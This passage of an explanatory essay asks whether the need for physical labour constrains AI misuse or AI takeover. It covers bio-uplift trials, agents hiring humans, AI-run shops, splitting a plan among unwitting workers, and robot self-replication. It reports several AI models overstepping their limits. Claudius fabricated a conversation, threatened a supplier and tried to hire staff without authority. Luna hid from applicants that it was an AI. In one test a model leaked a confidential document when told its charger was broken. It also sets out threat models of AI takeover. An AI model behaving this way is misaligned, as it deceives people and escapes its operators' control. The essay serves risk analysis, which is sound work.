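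The trial is also weak evidence about current AI. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end of the trial, so participants used older models for most of it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, the model that operated laboratory instruments and robot arms in Toronto. People may also have become better at getting help from such systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly once AI has access to tools that automate laboratory work.

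### Paying someone else to do it

A planner who lacks skill might try to buy it. CNAS (2024) warns that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let people outsource some of the expertise that has historically been a barrier. The research institute RAND examined 15 such laboratories around the world and discussed how they could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the study's abstract on Longterm Wiki.

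The concern is reasonable, but there are few of these laboratories. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay by a biology researcher who wants stronger protection against biological threats, argues that exaggerating a small danger alienates allies. RAND counted 15 of these laboratories, which supports the essay's claim that there are not hundreds. A small industry is also easier to supervise, but this one may grow, since Ginkgo and several universities are planning more automated laboratories.

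Paying others to do the work also leaves people involved. A cloud laboratory provides skilled help, but its staff still handle the materials and so witness the work. Ordinary contract services carry the same risk for a planner, because someone at the company has to read the request and do the job.

This protection depends on what the staff know and whether they are allowed to stop an order. CNAS reports that most cloud laboratories screen orders for malicious activity. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) treats the laboratories as a problem for export controls, the rules on what companies may supply abroad. It pairs these controls with outreach, in which officials explain the risks and the rules to companies that may be new to both.

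Checks on customers could work alongside checks on orders. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows a method that banks use against money laundering and applies it to users of biological AI tools. A research institution would first vouch for each user. Software would then screen what the tools produce, and a third layer would flag behaviour that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. This third layer is the most useful against an insider with genuine credentials. The same approach would suit cloud laboratories, which already need to know where to send data and bills.

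Such checks will matter more as laboratories need fewer staff. If systems like AutoDNA become common, the remaining staff will handle bottles and spare parts and may never learn what an experiment is for. Catching a harmful order would then depend on the software and whoever approves customers, rather than on laboratory staff.

### Better advice and smaller teams

Richard Moulange, who works on biological risks from AI, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is removing the tacit-knowledge barrier. He also points to AI-designed viruses that successfully infected bacteria in the laboratory. The designs are impressive, but they are little evidence of who could carry out the laboratory work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint about assessments that stop at the design stage applies here.

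AI agents, which can carry out long series of steps by themselves, may help with more than design. A RAND team has been exploring how these agents could lower the expertise that a biological weapon requires, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic acknowledged the danger as well as the promise, and said it doesn't offer protein design and other research biology in the generally available version of its most capable model.

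The restriction shows that Anthropic considers these abilities risky enough to give up some customers, but not how much the abilities help someone working in a lab. A model that excels at designing proteins could still miss a beginner's mislabelled tube. Cameras could help the model catch such mistakes by providing images of the work. The 2025 trial hardly tested this kind of help, because 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image.

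A second possibility is that AI helps people who already have some skill. They can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, and they need less practice. Hong and colleagues chose to study beginners, so we can't tell from their result how much a small experienced team would gain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts are better placed to use AI advice, though she doubts it would save them much laboratory work.

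Automation could also let such a team work with fewer people. If machines took over half of the routine work that ten people do, five might be enough, and half as many people could refuse to help or reveal the plan. But each of the five would have to know more, because the remaining work is the skilled part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that five people can't easily hold all the knowledge of ten specialists.

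The two sides disagree most about how quickly someone can acquire this knowledge with help. Repeating the trial with current models, with one group of beginners and one of trained scientists, would do much to settle this. The trial would be more informative if participants had to complete a harmless project from start to finish, including planning the supplies and fixing their own mistakes. Until then, the 2025 result is better evidence than the Soviet history or the models' scores on written tests, but it comes from systems that people no longer use.

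### Force at a distance

Moving something and putting it in place can depend less on skilled hands when the machine doesn't have to touch anything delicate. In the war in Ukraine, both armies use drones to strike targets many kilometres from the pilot, and ground robots carry supplies and weapons into places too dangerous for soldiers.

People still do much of the work around drones. Soldiers prepare and launch them, technicians repair them, and drivers bring batteries and spare parts. DJI counts about as many trained operators as farm drones, which gives a rough idea of the staffing. A war zone probably needs more people per working drone, because the enemy destroys equipment and interferes with its signals.

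An army already has these people, along with workshops and a supply system. A private group would have to find or replace them without attracting attention. The war is therefore good evidence that nobody needs to be at the site of an attack, but poor evidence that a few people could organise one.

Robots may also refuse harmful instructions. Google DeepMind says that in its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test, its newest supervising model resisted nearly all attempts to trick a robot into unsafe actions. Infobae reports the figure as 99.5%, up from 82% for an earlier model, while UA.News reports 98.8%, up from 73.5%.

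UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers and that only partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics have access so far. If someone notices a customer misusing it, Google should therefore be able to cut off that customer's access.

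## Hiring or deceiving people to do the physical work

A human or AI planner that can't get a robot to do a job may be able to get a person to do it by paying them, persuading them or misleading them about what the work is for. For example, it might pay a stranger $25 to plug in a charger. Where this works, the need for physical work is a weak check on any planner that can send messages and money.

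To hire someone from a distance, the planner needs money, clear instructions, and ways to reach people and check their work. People may refuse, become suspicious, or do the job badly without the planner finding out. The messages and payments also leave a record, even when the work goes well.

### Half a million workers and little sign of finished work

RentAHuman is a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical and online tasks. An agent can post a task or search for workers through a programming interface, without anyone filling in a form. The company says more than 500,000 people from over a hundred countries have registered, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

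There is much less evidence that they get any work done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One listing can have places for hundreds of people, and together the listings offered 12,049. Requesters had filled at most 295 of these (2.4%), and one of the paper's tables implies that the true number was about 100. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed nobody had been hired.

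Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters get the work done during the application stage and never pay for it. One of the two applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. One attempt can't show that this is common, and the requester may have just abandoned the task. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

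By the end of May there were more listings, but still little evidence of finished work. YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. All but one came from RentAHuman, because two rival sites were almost empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. He studied what requesters asked for, not what workers did, so the number of tasks people have completed through the site remains unknown.

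It is also unclear how often an AI agent decided to hire anyone. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, and one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. That suggests automation, but a person could have written the program and chosen the tasks. The site labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers could not rely on the labels to tell whether an AI agent was hiring them.

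After excluding advertisements and other listings that asked for no work, YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the remaining 779 required some action in the physical world. The share was 75.0% for listings whose requester the site labelled as an agent or bot, and 44.7% for those labelled as human. This might mean that software uses the site mainly for what it can't do itself. But all 72 agent-or-bot listings came from only 20 requester names, and 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

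Some of the February listings were plainly abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests for fraudulent accounts, impersonation in job interviews, and fake social media activity. The most worrying physical task was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. But they also counted as abusive a request to meet someone at a door in Barcelona with a cold drink, and several to phone a public library about its opening hours. Their six categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, but the paper gives the number as 51 elsewhere. None of their examples involves injuring anyone or damaging property.

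Requesters also have to check whether the work was done. They asked for a photo in 37.1% of YeckehZaare's 779 listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%. A photo can confirm that someone delivered a drink, but not that a solution is pure or that a hidden connector is fully in place. Asking for more proof makes the requester more certain, but it also creates more evidence of who did what and may make the worker wonder why the requester needs it.

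### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, has given AI agents real shops to run. It first worked with Anthropic, which let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment's second phase. Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where AI managers choose the staff.

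| Experiment | What the AI decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Stock, prices and when to ask for restocking | Supplied the goods, filled the fridge and corrected errors |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, plus suppliers and custom products | Approved purchases, delivered goods, stacked shelves and sorted out disputes |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours and whom to hire | Signed the lease, provided the money, employed the staff and served customers |
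| Andon Café, Stockholm | Stock and whom to hire | Provided the money, made the coffee and served it |

In the first phase, Claudius used an email tool to request physical help, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop. The tool couldn't send real emails, so Claudius couldn't hire an outsider. According to Anthropic, it lost money and invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

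In the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, but people could still fool Claudius. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. An AI recruiter that believes what it is told would have trouble with workers who lie about what they have done.

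Claudius also tried to hire someone without permission. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. It backed down after another employee told it that it had no authority to hire and that the offer was below California's minimum wage. In this small case, an agent sought human labour on its own initiative, but for an ordinary purpose and without trying to hide it.

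Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026, is better evidence about hiring. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

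Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse people and put off good candidates. The fact it withheld to make recruiting easier was about itself, not the work. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the experiment can't show whether people would work for an AI with no company behind it.

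Supervising the staff proved harder than hiring them. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs' staff eventually told it to look up the policy. It first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his manager was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

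Lateness is easy to measure, so a manager that handles it this badly would probably be even worse at spotting a poorly made part or a worker who is hiding something. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model might do better, as newer models did in Project Vend.

Sources disagree about how independent Luna is. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults its human board when tools break or it is unsure about strategy. The Next Web says that every important decision has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, since Luna chose the staff, but Luna's description of its own work isn't independent evidence.

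The Stockholm café shows how much an AI manager can depend on its workers' judgement. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and oversees almost everything except making and serving the coffee, according to the Associated Press (2026). In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes both examples from Andon Labs' account.

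The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what a café is for, but workers misled about a job's purpose can't correct its instructions that way. Workers can also get stuck if they are told too little or given too little authority. When two doctors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

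### What human recruiters have already done

People were hiring strangers online for dishonest work long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from the early 2010s that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. They also cite research on anonymous criminal markets, which tended to reappear after police closed them.

In Europe, recruiters have paid people they knew only online to commit arson and other sabotage, and courts have convicted some of the attackers. The recruiter doesn't have to be in the same country. But setting a fire takes little skill, so these cases are poor evidence that someone could hire a stranger to do delicate laboratory work.

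An AI recruiter could do much of what these human recruiters do, since a large part of the work is sending messages and arranging payment. It would still need money and accounts. Luna and Claudius got theirs from companies that wanted the experiments to happen. A criminal could provide them to an AI agent to save time, but a human would still be behind the plan.

An agent acting on its own would have to earn or steal the money. In its report on the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warns that criminals could use AI managers to finance their activities, and that more capable AI systems might one day have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. So far the shops are weak evidence that an agent could earn its own money. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its starting money left, and Andon Market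 hasn't made a profit.

### Can innocent-looking parts add up to a harmful whole?

A planner might divide the work so that no worker sees anything suspicious. One person buys something, another carries it and a third takes a photograph. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only their own task, not its purpose. Workers who don't understand the plan can't refuse on moral grounds or reveal it to others.

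Dividing the work makes each person less likely to report it, but it takes more people, and each of them can make a mistake. Suppose a plan needs three people who understand it, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it and a 90% chance of doing the work properly. There's a 34% chance that nobody reports the plan (0.7³) and a 73% chance that all the work is done properly (0.9³). If these are independent, the chance of both is about 25%.

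Suppose the planner divides the same work among 30 strangers, and each task looks so harmless that only 2% of people would report it. The chance that nobody reports anything rises to 55%. But if each stranger still has a 90% chance of getting the task right, the chance that all 30 get it right is only 4%, and the plan's overall chance of success falls to about 2%.

These numbers are invented, and dividing the work could go better for the planner than in this example. A report from one of the 30 people does less damage because that person knows only a fragment of the plan. The planner could also have failed tasks redone if it can tell which ones failed. That is fairly easy with a delivery but much harder with a chemical preparation, where a mistake may not show until somebody tries to use the result.

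Someone also has to combine the parts. That person sees more of the plan than anyone else and has to solve the problem when the parts don't fit. In the OpenAI and Ginkgo protein project, staff had to find out at the bench why identical mixtures gave different results. They knew what the experiment was supposed to produce, whereas someone told only to move liquid from one tube to another would have had no reason to investigate.

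Dividing the work therefore suits errands better than skilled preparation or assembly. It helps most with obtaining and transporting things, which are seldom the hardest part of an attack. A planner could hire a skilled person under a false pretext, but skilled people are better at recognising what their work could be used for. If the work is dangerous, a worker who hasn't been warned about a hazard may be injured, which brings in doctors and perhaps the police.

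Nobody seems to have tested how often people see through such a scheme. Researchers could hire workers for the separate parts of a harmless project, plant a warning sign in some of the tasks and count how many people ask questions or refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes a similar test of whether people who supervise AI agents notice planted errors.

### Who is in a position to notice

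A platform can see every task an account posts, while each worker may see only one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that task filters therefore have to judge combinations of steps that look harmless separately. For example, a request to call a library and ask when it opens is innocent by itself, but may look suspicious alongside ten other requests about the same building.

Simpler filters would catch crude abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and they judged 51 of those to be abusive. RentAHuman showed no sign of using anything similar in its first weeks. The result overstates how well the rules work, though, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings, and settled the labels of two doubtful listings after the rules had flagged them. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially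 if the people posting them were careful.

Banks and payment companies check who their customers are and look for unusual payments, such as many small sums to strangers. Of the 303 listings, 290 quoted prices in dollars or euros and only 13 in cryptocurrency, so these companies could probably see much of any money requesters paid.

An AI agent can't take on an employer's legal duties by itself. Someone has to sign the lease, employ the staff and take responsibility for what happens to them. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no way to make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

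Such controls can stop an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes, but they don't protect against an operator who is planning harm, which is the only kind of misuse Mehta and Deshkumar observed directly. They also found hints of agents acting on their own but couldn't rule out that a person was directing them. The remaining checks on a malicious operator are the platform, the bank and the worker. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to show workers whether a person or a program posted each task, and to warn them about risky kinds of work.

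## How many people an AI system would need to keep itself running

An AI system that acted against human control would still depend on the people who maintain its computers. How many people it would need depends on its aim. A single harmful act would require physical work only once, perhaps for a few hours. To keep running for months, the system would need electricity, cooling and repairs. To keep running for decades, it would also need new chips and machines, and the mines and transport that supply the materials.

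Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. She explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the term covers equipment as well as software. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair the power supply, mine quartz, etch chips and put up new buildings.

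### From the data centre back to the mine

The table lists each stage the AI system depends on, from the computers back to the raw materials. The last column is a rough estimate of how long each stage could go without people before computing power began to fall.

| Stage | Work that people do | What machines can already do | Time without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Replace failed servers, cables and cooling parts | Move computing off a failed server, or plug in memory cards at a factory workstation | Weeks to months |
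| Power plants and grid | Deliver fuel, repair lines and transformers | Balance supply and demand | Hours to months, depending on the fuel |
| Spare parts | Make, store and deliver them | Pick warehouse goods and load parts onto production lines | Months to years |
| Chip factories | Fix and adjust the machines | Much of the routine handling | Years |
| Mines and transport | Repair machinery, load and unload | Drive on mapped routes | Years |

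People do the repairs at nearly every stage, and repair is among the kinds of work that robots do least. Backup equipment can postpone repairs, but not for long. Suppose a data centre needs all 20 of its shared components, such as pumps and transformers, to keep running, and each fails once in ten years on average. With no repairs and no backups, the chance that the data centre is still running after a year is about 14%. One backup for each component raises that to 83%, but the chance of lasting five years is only 3%.

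An AI system could keep running without a chip factory for much longer than without a technician. If 5% of its servers failed each year, a stock of one spare for every working server would last about 20 years, as long as the spares didn't deteriorate in storage and something could install them. The system would need a factory much sooner if it were to grow.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the AI and robotics journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. A Soviet weapons plant took five years to succeed despite having detailed instructions and samples, which suggests he isn't exaggerating much.

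Cotra answers that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, and that a sufficiently capable system could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is the stronger one for chips, because demand for them is so high, but it is weaker for the many obscure suppliers further back in the supply chain, where automation would earn less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those suppliers' work.

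### How much of the work is physical, and how many people do it

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that physical work takes up about 35% of US working hours. It also estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of all working hours, 44% with software agents and 13% with robots. If the robots' 13% is all physical work, robots could do a little over a third of physical work, and the rest, about 22% of all working hours, would still need people.

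These figures describe what is technically possible, including with technology that has only worked in a laboratory. Yee and colleagues count any machine that automates physical work as a robot, whether or not it uses AI. The physical share would be higher for the industries that keep AI running, because the US economy as a whole includes many offices, shops and schools.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agrees. That is around 1% of the world's workers. Neither derives the number from staffing records. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people and robots at each stage, and track how the number of people changes.

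The number of people also depends on how much AI there is to sustain. Tens of millions of people support an industry that serves customers worldwide. A system running only a few copies of itself in one building, with solar panels and a stock of parts, might need only a handful of technicians for some years. It would be far less powerful than one that operated worldwide, and much easier to switch off.

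### Workers with cameras and earpieces

An AI system that can direct people may not have to wait for robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the physical economy to go through a stage of AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would watch them, advise them from moment to moment and coordinate whole factories. This stage needs no progress in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI systems are clever enough.

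Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better guidance would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. (The product is 12, which they round down.) Doubling the physical work would take more than half the hours that Americans now spend on other work. On McKinsey's figures, that is possible only if software agents first take over much of the office work.

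Only the first two factors would reduce the number of people an AI system depends on, because the third comes from adding workers. Together, the first two make each worker six times as productive. The next table starts from 30 million people, one reading of "tens of millions", and shows how many people an AI population of the same size would need if robots then took over most of the remaining work.

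| Situation | People needed |
|---|---|
| Today | 30 million |
| AI directs the workers, with no new robots | 5 million |
| Robots also do 95% of the remaining work | 250,000 |
| Robots do 99% | 50,000 |
| Robots do 99.9% | 5,000 |

The sixfold gain is probably too high for this supply chain. Davidson and Hadshar get it by comparing average workers and firms with the best ones, and the leading chip makers are already among the best. But even a twofold gain would reduce the number of people needed by 15 million without any new robots.

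The table also doesn't account for where people need to be. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine, and that people have to climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. If 10,000 sites each need one hour of human help a week, the total is only 250 full-time jobs, but somebody has to be within reach of every site. This is why Lee rejects Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots.

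Cotra cares about the number because a small one changes the risk. Tens of millions of people can withhold their labour from AI systems that need them, but if the systems need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Human labour would then stop being a check on AI systems well before the number reached zero.

### How quickly robots could build more robots

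Davidson and Hadshar argue that once robots can do all the work of making robots, their number will grow in a feedback loop, with robots building factories that build more robots. They estimate how long the first doubling would take in two ways, assuming today's machines and unlimited AI labour to control them.

One estimate is that factories making only more factories would take about two years to reproduce their own value. It is based on US manufacturing in 2022, which added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the estimate's note gives billions, evidently by mistake). Running the factories day and night under better management might cut the time to a year.

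The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its price. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. New factories take longer than that to build, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to about a year. By the end of the appendix their estimate is "a few years", and they call the whole note rough. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

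*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with better data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output and needed no human workers. Output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumers. Growth is slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

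This result depends on a large assumption, which is that AI can already do all human cognitive work and that such an AI could also control robots well enough to replace every worker. Binder's tables can show how fast such an economy would grow, but not whether robots will get that good.

He also prices the robots optimistically. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Yee and colleagues put advanced humanoids at $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States and say most run for two to four hours on a charge. UBTech admits that its Walker S2 can be as little as 30% as productive as a person. At the same wage, a $150,000 robot with that productivity would take nearly two years to pay for itself, even if it never broke down or stopped to charge.

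### Counting doublings

If the number of robots R doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach a target T is

d × log₂(T/R)

IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If R is that number and T is 10 million, the low end of Cotra's guess, the stock has to double 8.6 times. For the doubling time, the table uses both Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year and the six years that the last real doubling took.

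| Doubling time | Each robot replaces one worker | Each robot does half a worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 72 months | 52 years | 58 years |

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. Starting from 100,000 humanoids would save only two doublings. Shipments have recently grown more than fivefold in a year, and if the stock grew at that pace, it would pass 10 million in under four years. But young industries rarely keep growing so fast, and most of these robots went to research, shows and data collection.

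Growth could also speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, the one-year row falls from 8.6 years to about 5.2. If growth kept accelerating this way, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so there must be a limit to how fast it can grow. Davidson and Hadshar look to animals for that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

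The formula leaves out wear, which slows growth. Suppose factories make enough robots to double the stock each year, but a robot lasts only two years on average. About half of the stock wears out each year, so the real doubling time rises to 3.6 years, and reaching 10 million takes 31 years. If robots lasted less than about 17 months, the stock would shrink. Lee objects to the fast forecasts mostly for this reason. He doubts that anyone is close to a humanoid as cheap, durable and easy to repair as a human body, and notes that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying.

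Robot counts are most misleading when robots can't do part of a job. If a robot does everything a worker does at half the speed, two robots can replace the worker, and the delay is the time it takes the number of robots to double. But if it can do only 95% of the job, no number of robots can replace the worker. Factories already have 5 million industrial robots, one doubling short of the target, but welding arms can't change a failed pump, however many there are.

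Binder thinks this case matters little. If people must still do one task in 20, those whom robots replace elsewhere can move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects someone to have automated the task by then. His argument supports continued growth, but it doesn't show that the economy could run without people. After 20-fold growth, the entire workforce would be doing the task that only people could do, and the economy would stop without them.

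### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks the main obstacle for humanoids is control, while Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and durability. RoboDojo provides some evidence for Cotra's view, because experts completed every task using the same arms as the best policy, which succeeded 12.8% of the time. It provides no evidence about how long the arms would last.

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-managed shops, ran a test that required no hands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave general language models control of a small wheeled robot with no arms. The models could drive, turn, take photos, consult a map and send messages. Their job was to fetch butter for someone in an office. The researchers tested the whole job and five parts of it, with five runs of each. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand controlled the same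 robot through a web page.

People succeeded 95% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 runs (40%). When the person expecting the butter had moved, no model noticed and asked where they had gone. Most models also didn't wait for somebody to take the butter, and one left six seconds after announcing its arrival.

A version of Gemini that Google DeepMind had trained specially for robots scored 27%, lower than the general version. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training doesn't improve practical intelligence, but the gap is four runs out of 30 and could easily be chance. In a more telling failure, which was accidental, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning to people and drove off the edge.

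The researchers also tried to pressure the models by making them believe that the battery was low and the charger was broken. They offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but it may not have understood that the document was confidential, so this is weak evidence that a model would break rules to keep running.

These models date from 2025, and two experiments with robot dogs show how fast one part of the skill has improved. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint.

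In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams had finished |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

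The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller could fetch it with practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct their next push. Ilie et al. also report that a colleague with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

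Controlling joints directly is harder still. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that language models completed between 0% and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when they moved the arm themselves. None got a simulated humanoid off the floor. Even these results overstate the models' abilities, because the simulator paused while they generated each response. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, and the models produced fewer than one per second.

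Language models don't need to control every joint if a faster policy can do it for them, as in Helix. But when models only had to steer a real robot dog with a ready-made walking policy, they still all failed to complete one loop of an office corridor. One saw its target reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door. A data-centre technician has to find the right machine in a row of identical ones, so a poor sense of location would matter there as much as poor dexterity.

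### When people expect self-sufficiency

Cotra and Lee use the same definition and come to very different dates.

| Forecaster | Chance of self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Less than 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, 10 to 20% that it never happens |

These forecasts are two people's judgements, not a survey. Both concern the whole supply chain running without people, which requires much more than a robot that can do most housework or factory jobs.

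The disagreement is largely about how quickly wide deployment follows a working prototype. Six years before writing, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to a fleet of 100 million or more. Cotra replies in Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt its own technology, so she doubts that deployment there would lag capability by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for software and chip design. Power lines and mines belong to slower industries, although AI companies could buy into them.

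Cotra bases her forecast partly on humanoids, but she also thinks very capable AI might invent small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves without factories. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but thinks it could take decades to develop, and trends in robot shipments can't show who is right.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path into three steps that are easier to recognise. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all without people, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming has had powerful machines for a century but hasn't reached adequacy, because without people the tractors would sit idle. For the chips, power plants and factories that sustain AI, adequacy roughly corresponds to bare self-sufficiency.

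People might not notice when an AI system first became able to keep itself running without them. Companies have no reason to dismiss all their workers when machines can only just run the plants alone, so people would still be working in every plant, and it would be unclear whether any of them were essential.

### Harm that doesn't require self-sufficiency

An AI system that still needed people would not survive killing them all, so a system that wants to survive such an attack must first become self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence treats self-sufficiency as useful to forecast for that reason. But a system's dependence on people protects them only by deterrence, which fails if the system doesn't care whether it keeps running or wrongly believes it can manage alone. It also wouldn't deter a person who uses AI to cause a catastrophe and doesn't care whether data centres stay open.

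Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical jobs. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and many have kept power for decades by paying some of those people and frightening the rest. Lee expects human labour to remain essential for a long time. But he also thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people follow its instructions through earpieces would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

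Binder is concerned about human rulers. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their governments. A state with automated factories and weapons would need its citizens much less. They would lose that power gradually as machines took over more of the work, even if no AI system became self-sufficient or acted against its owners.
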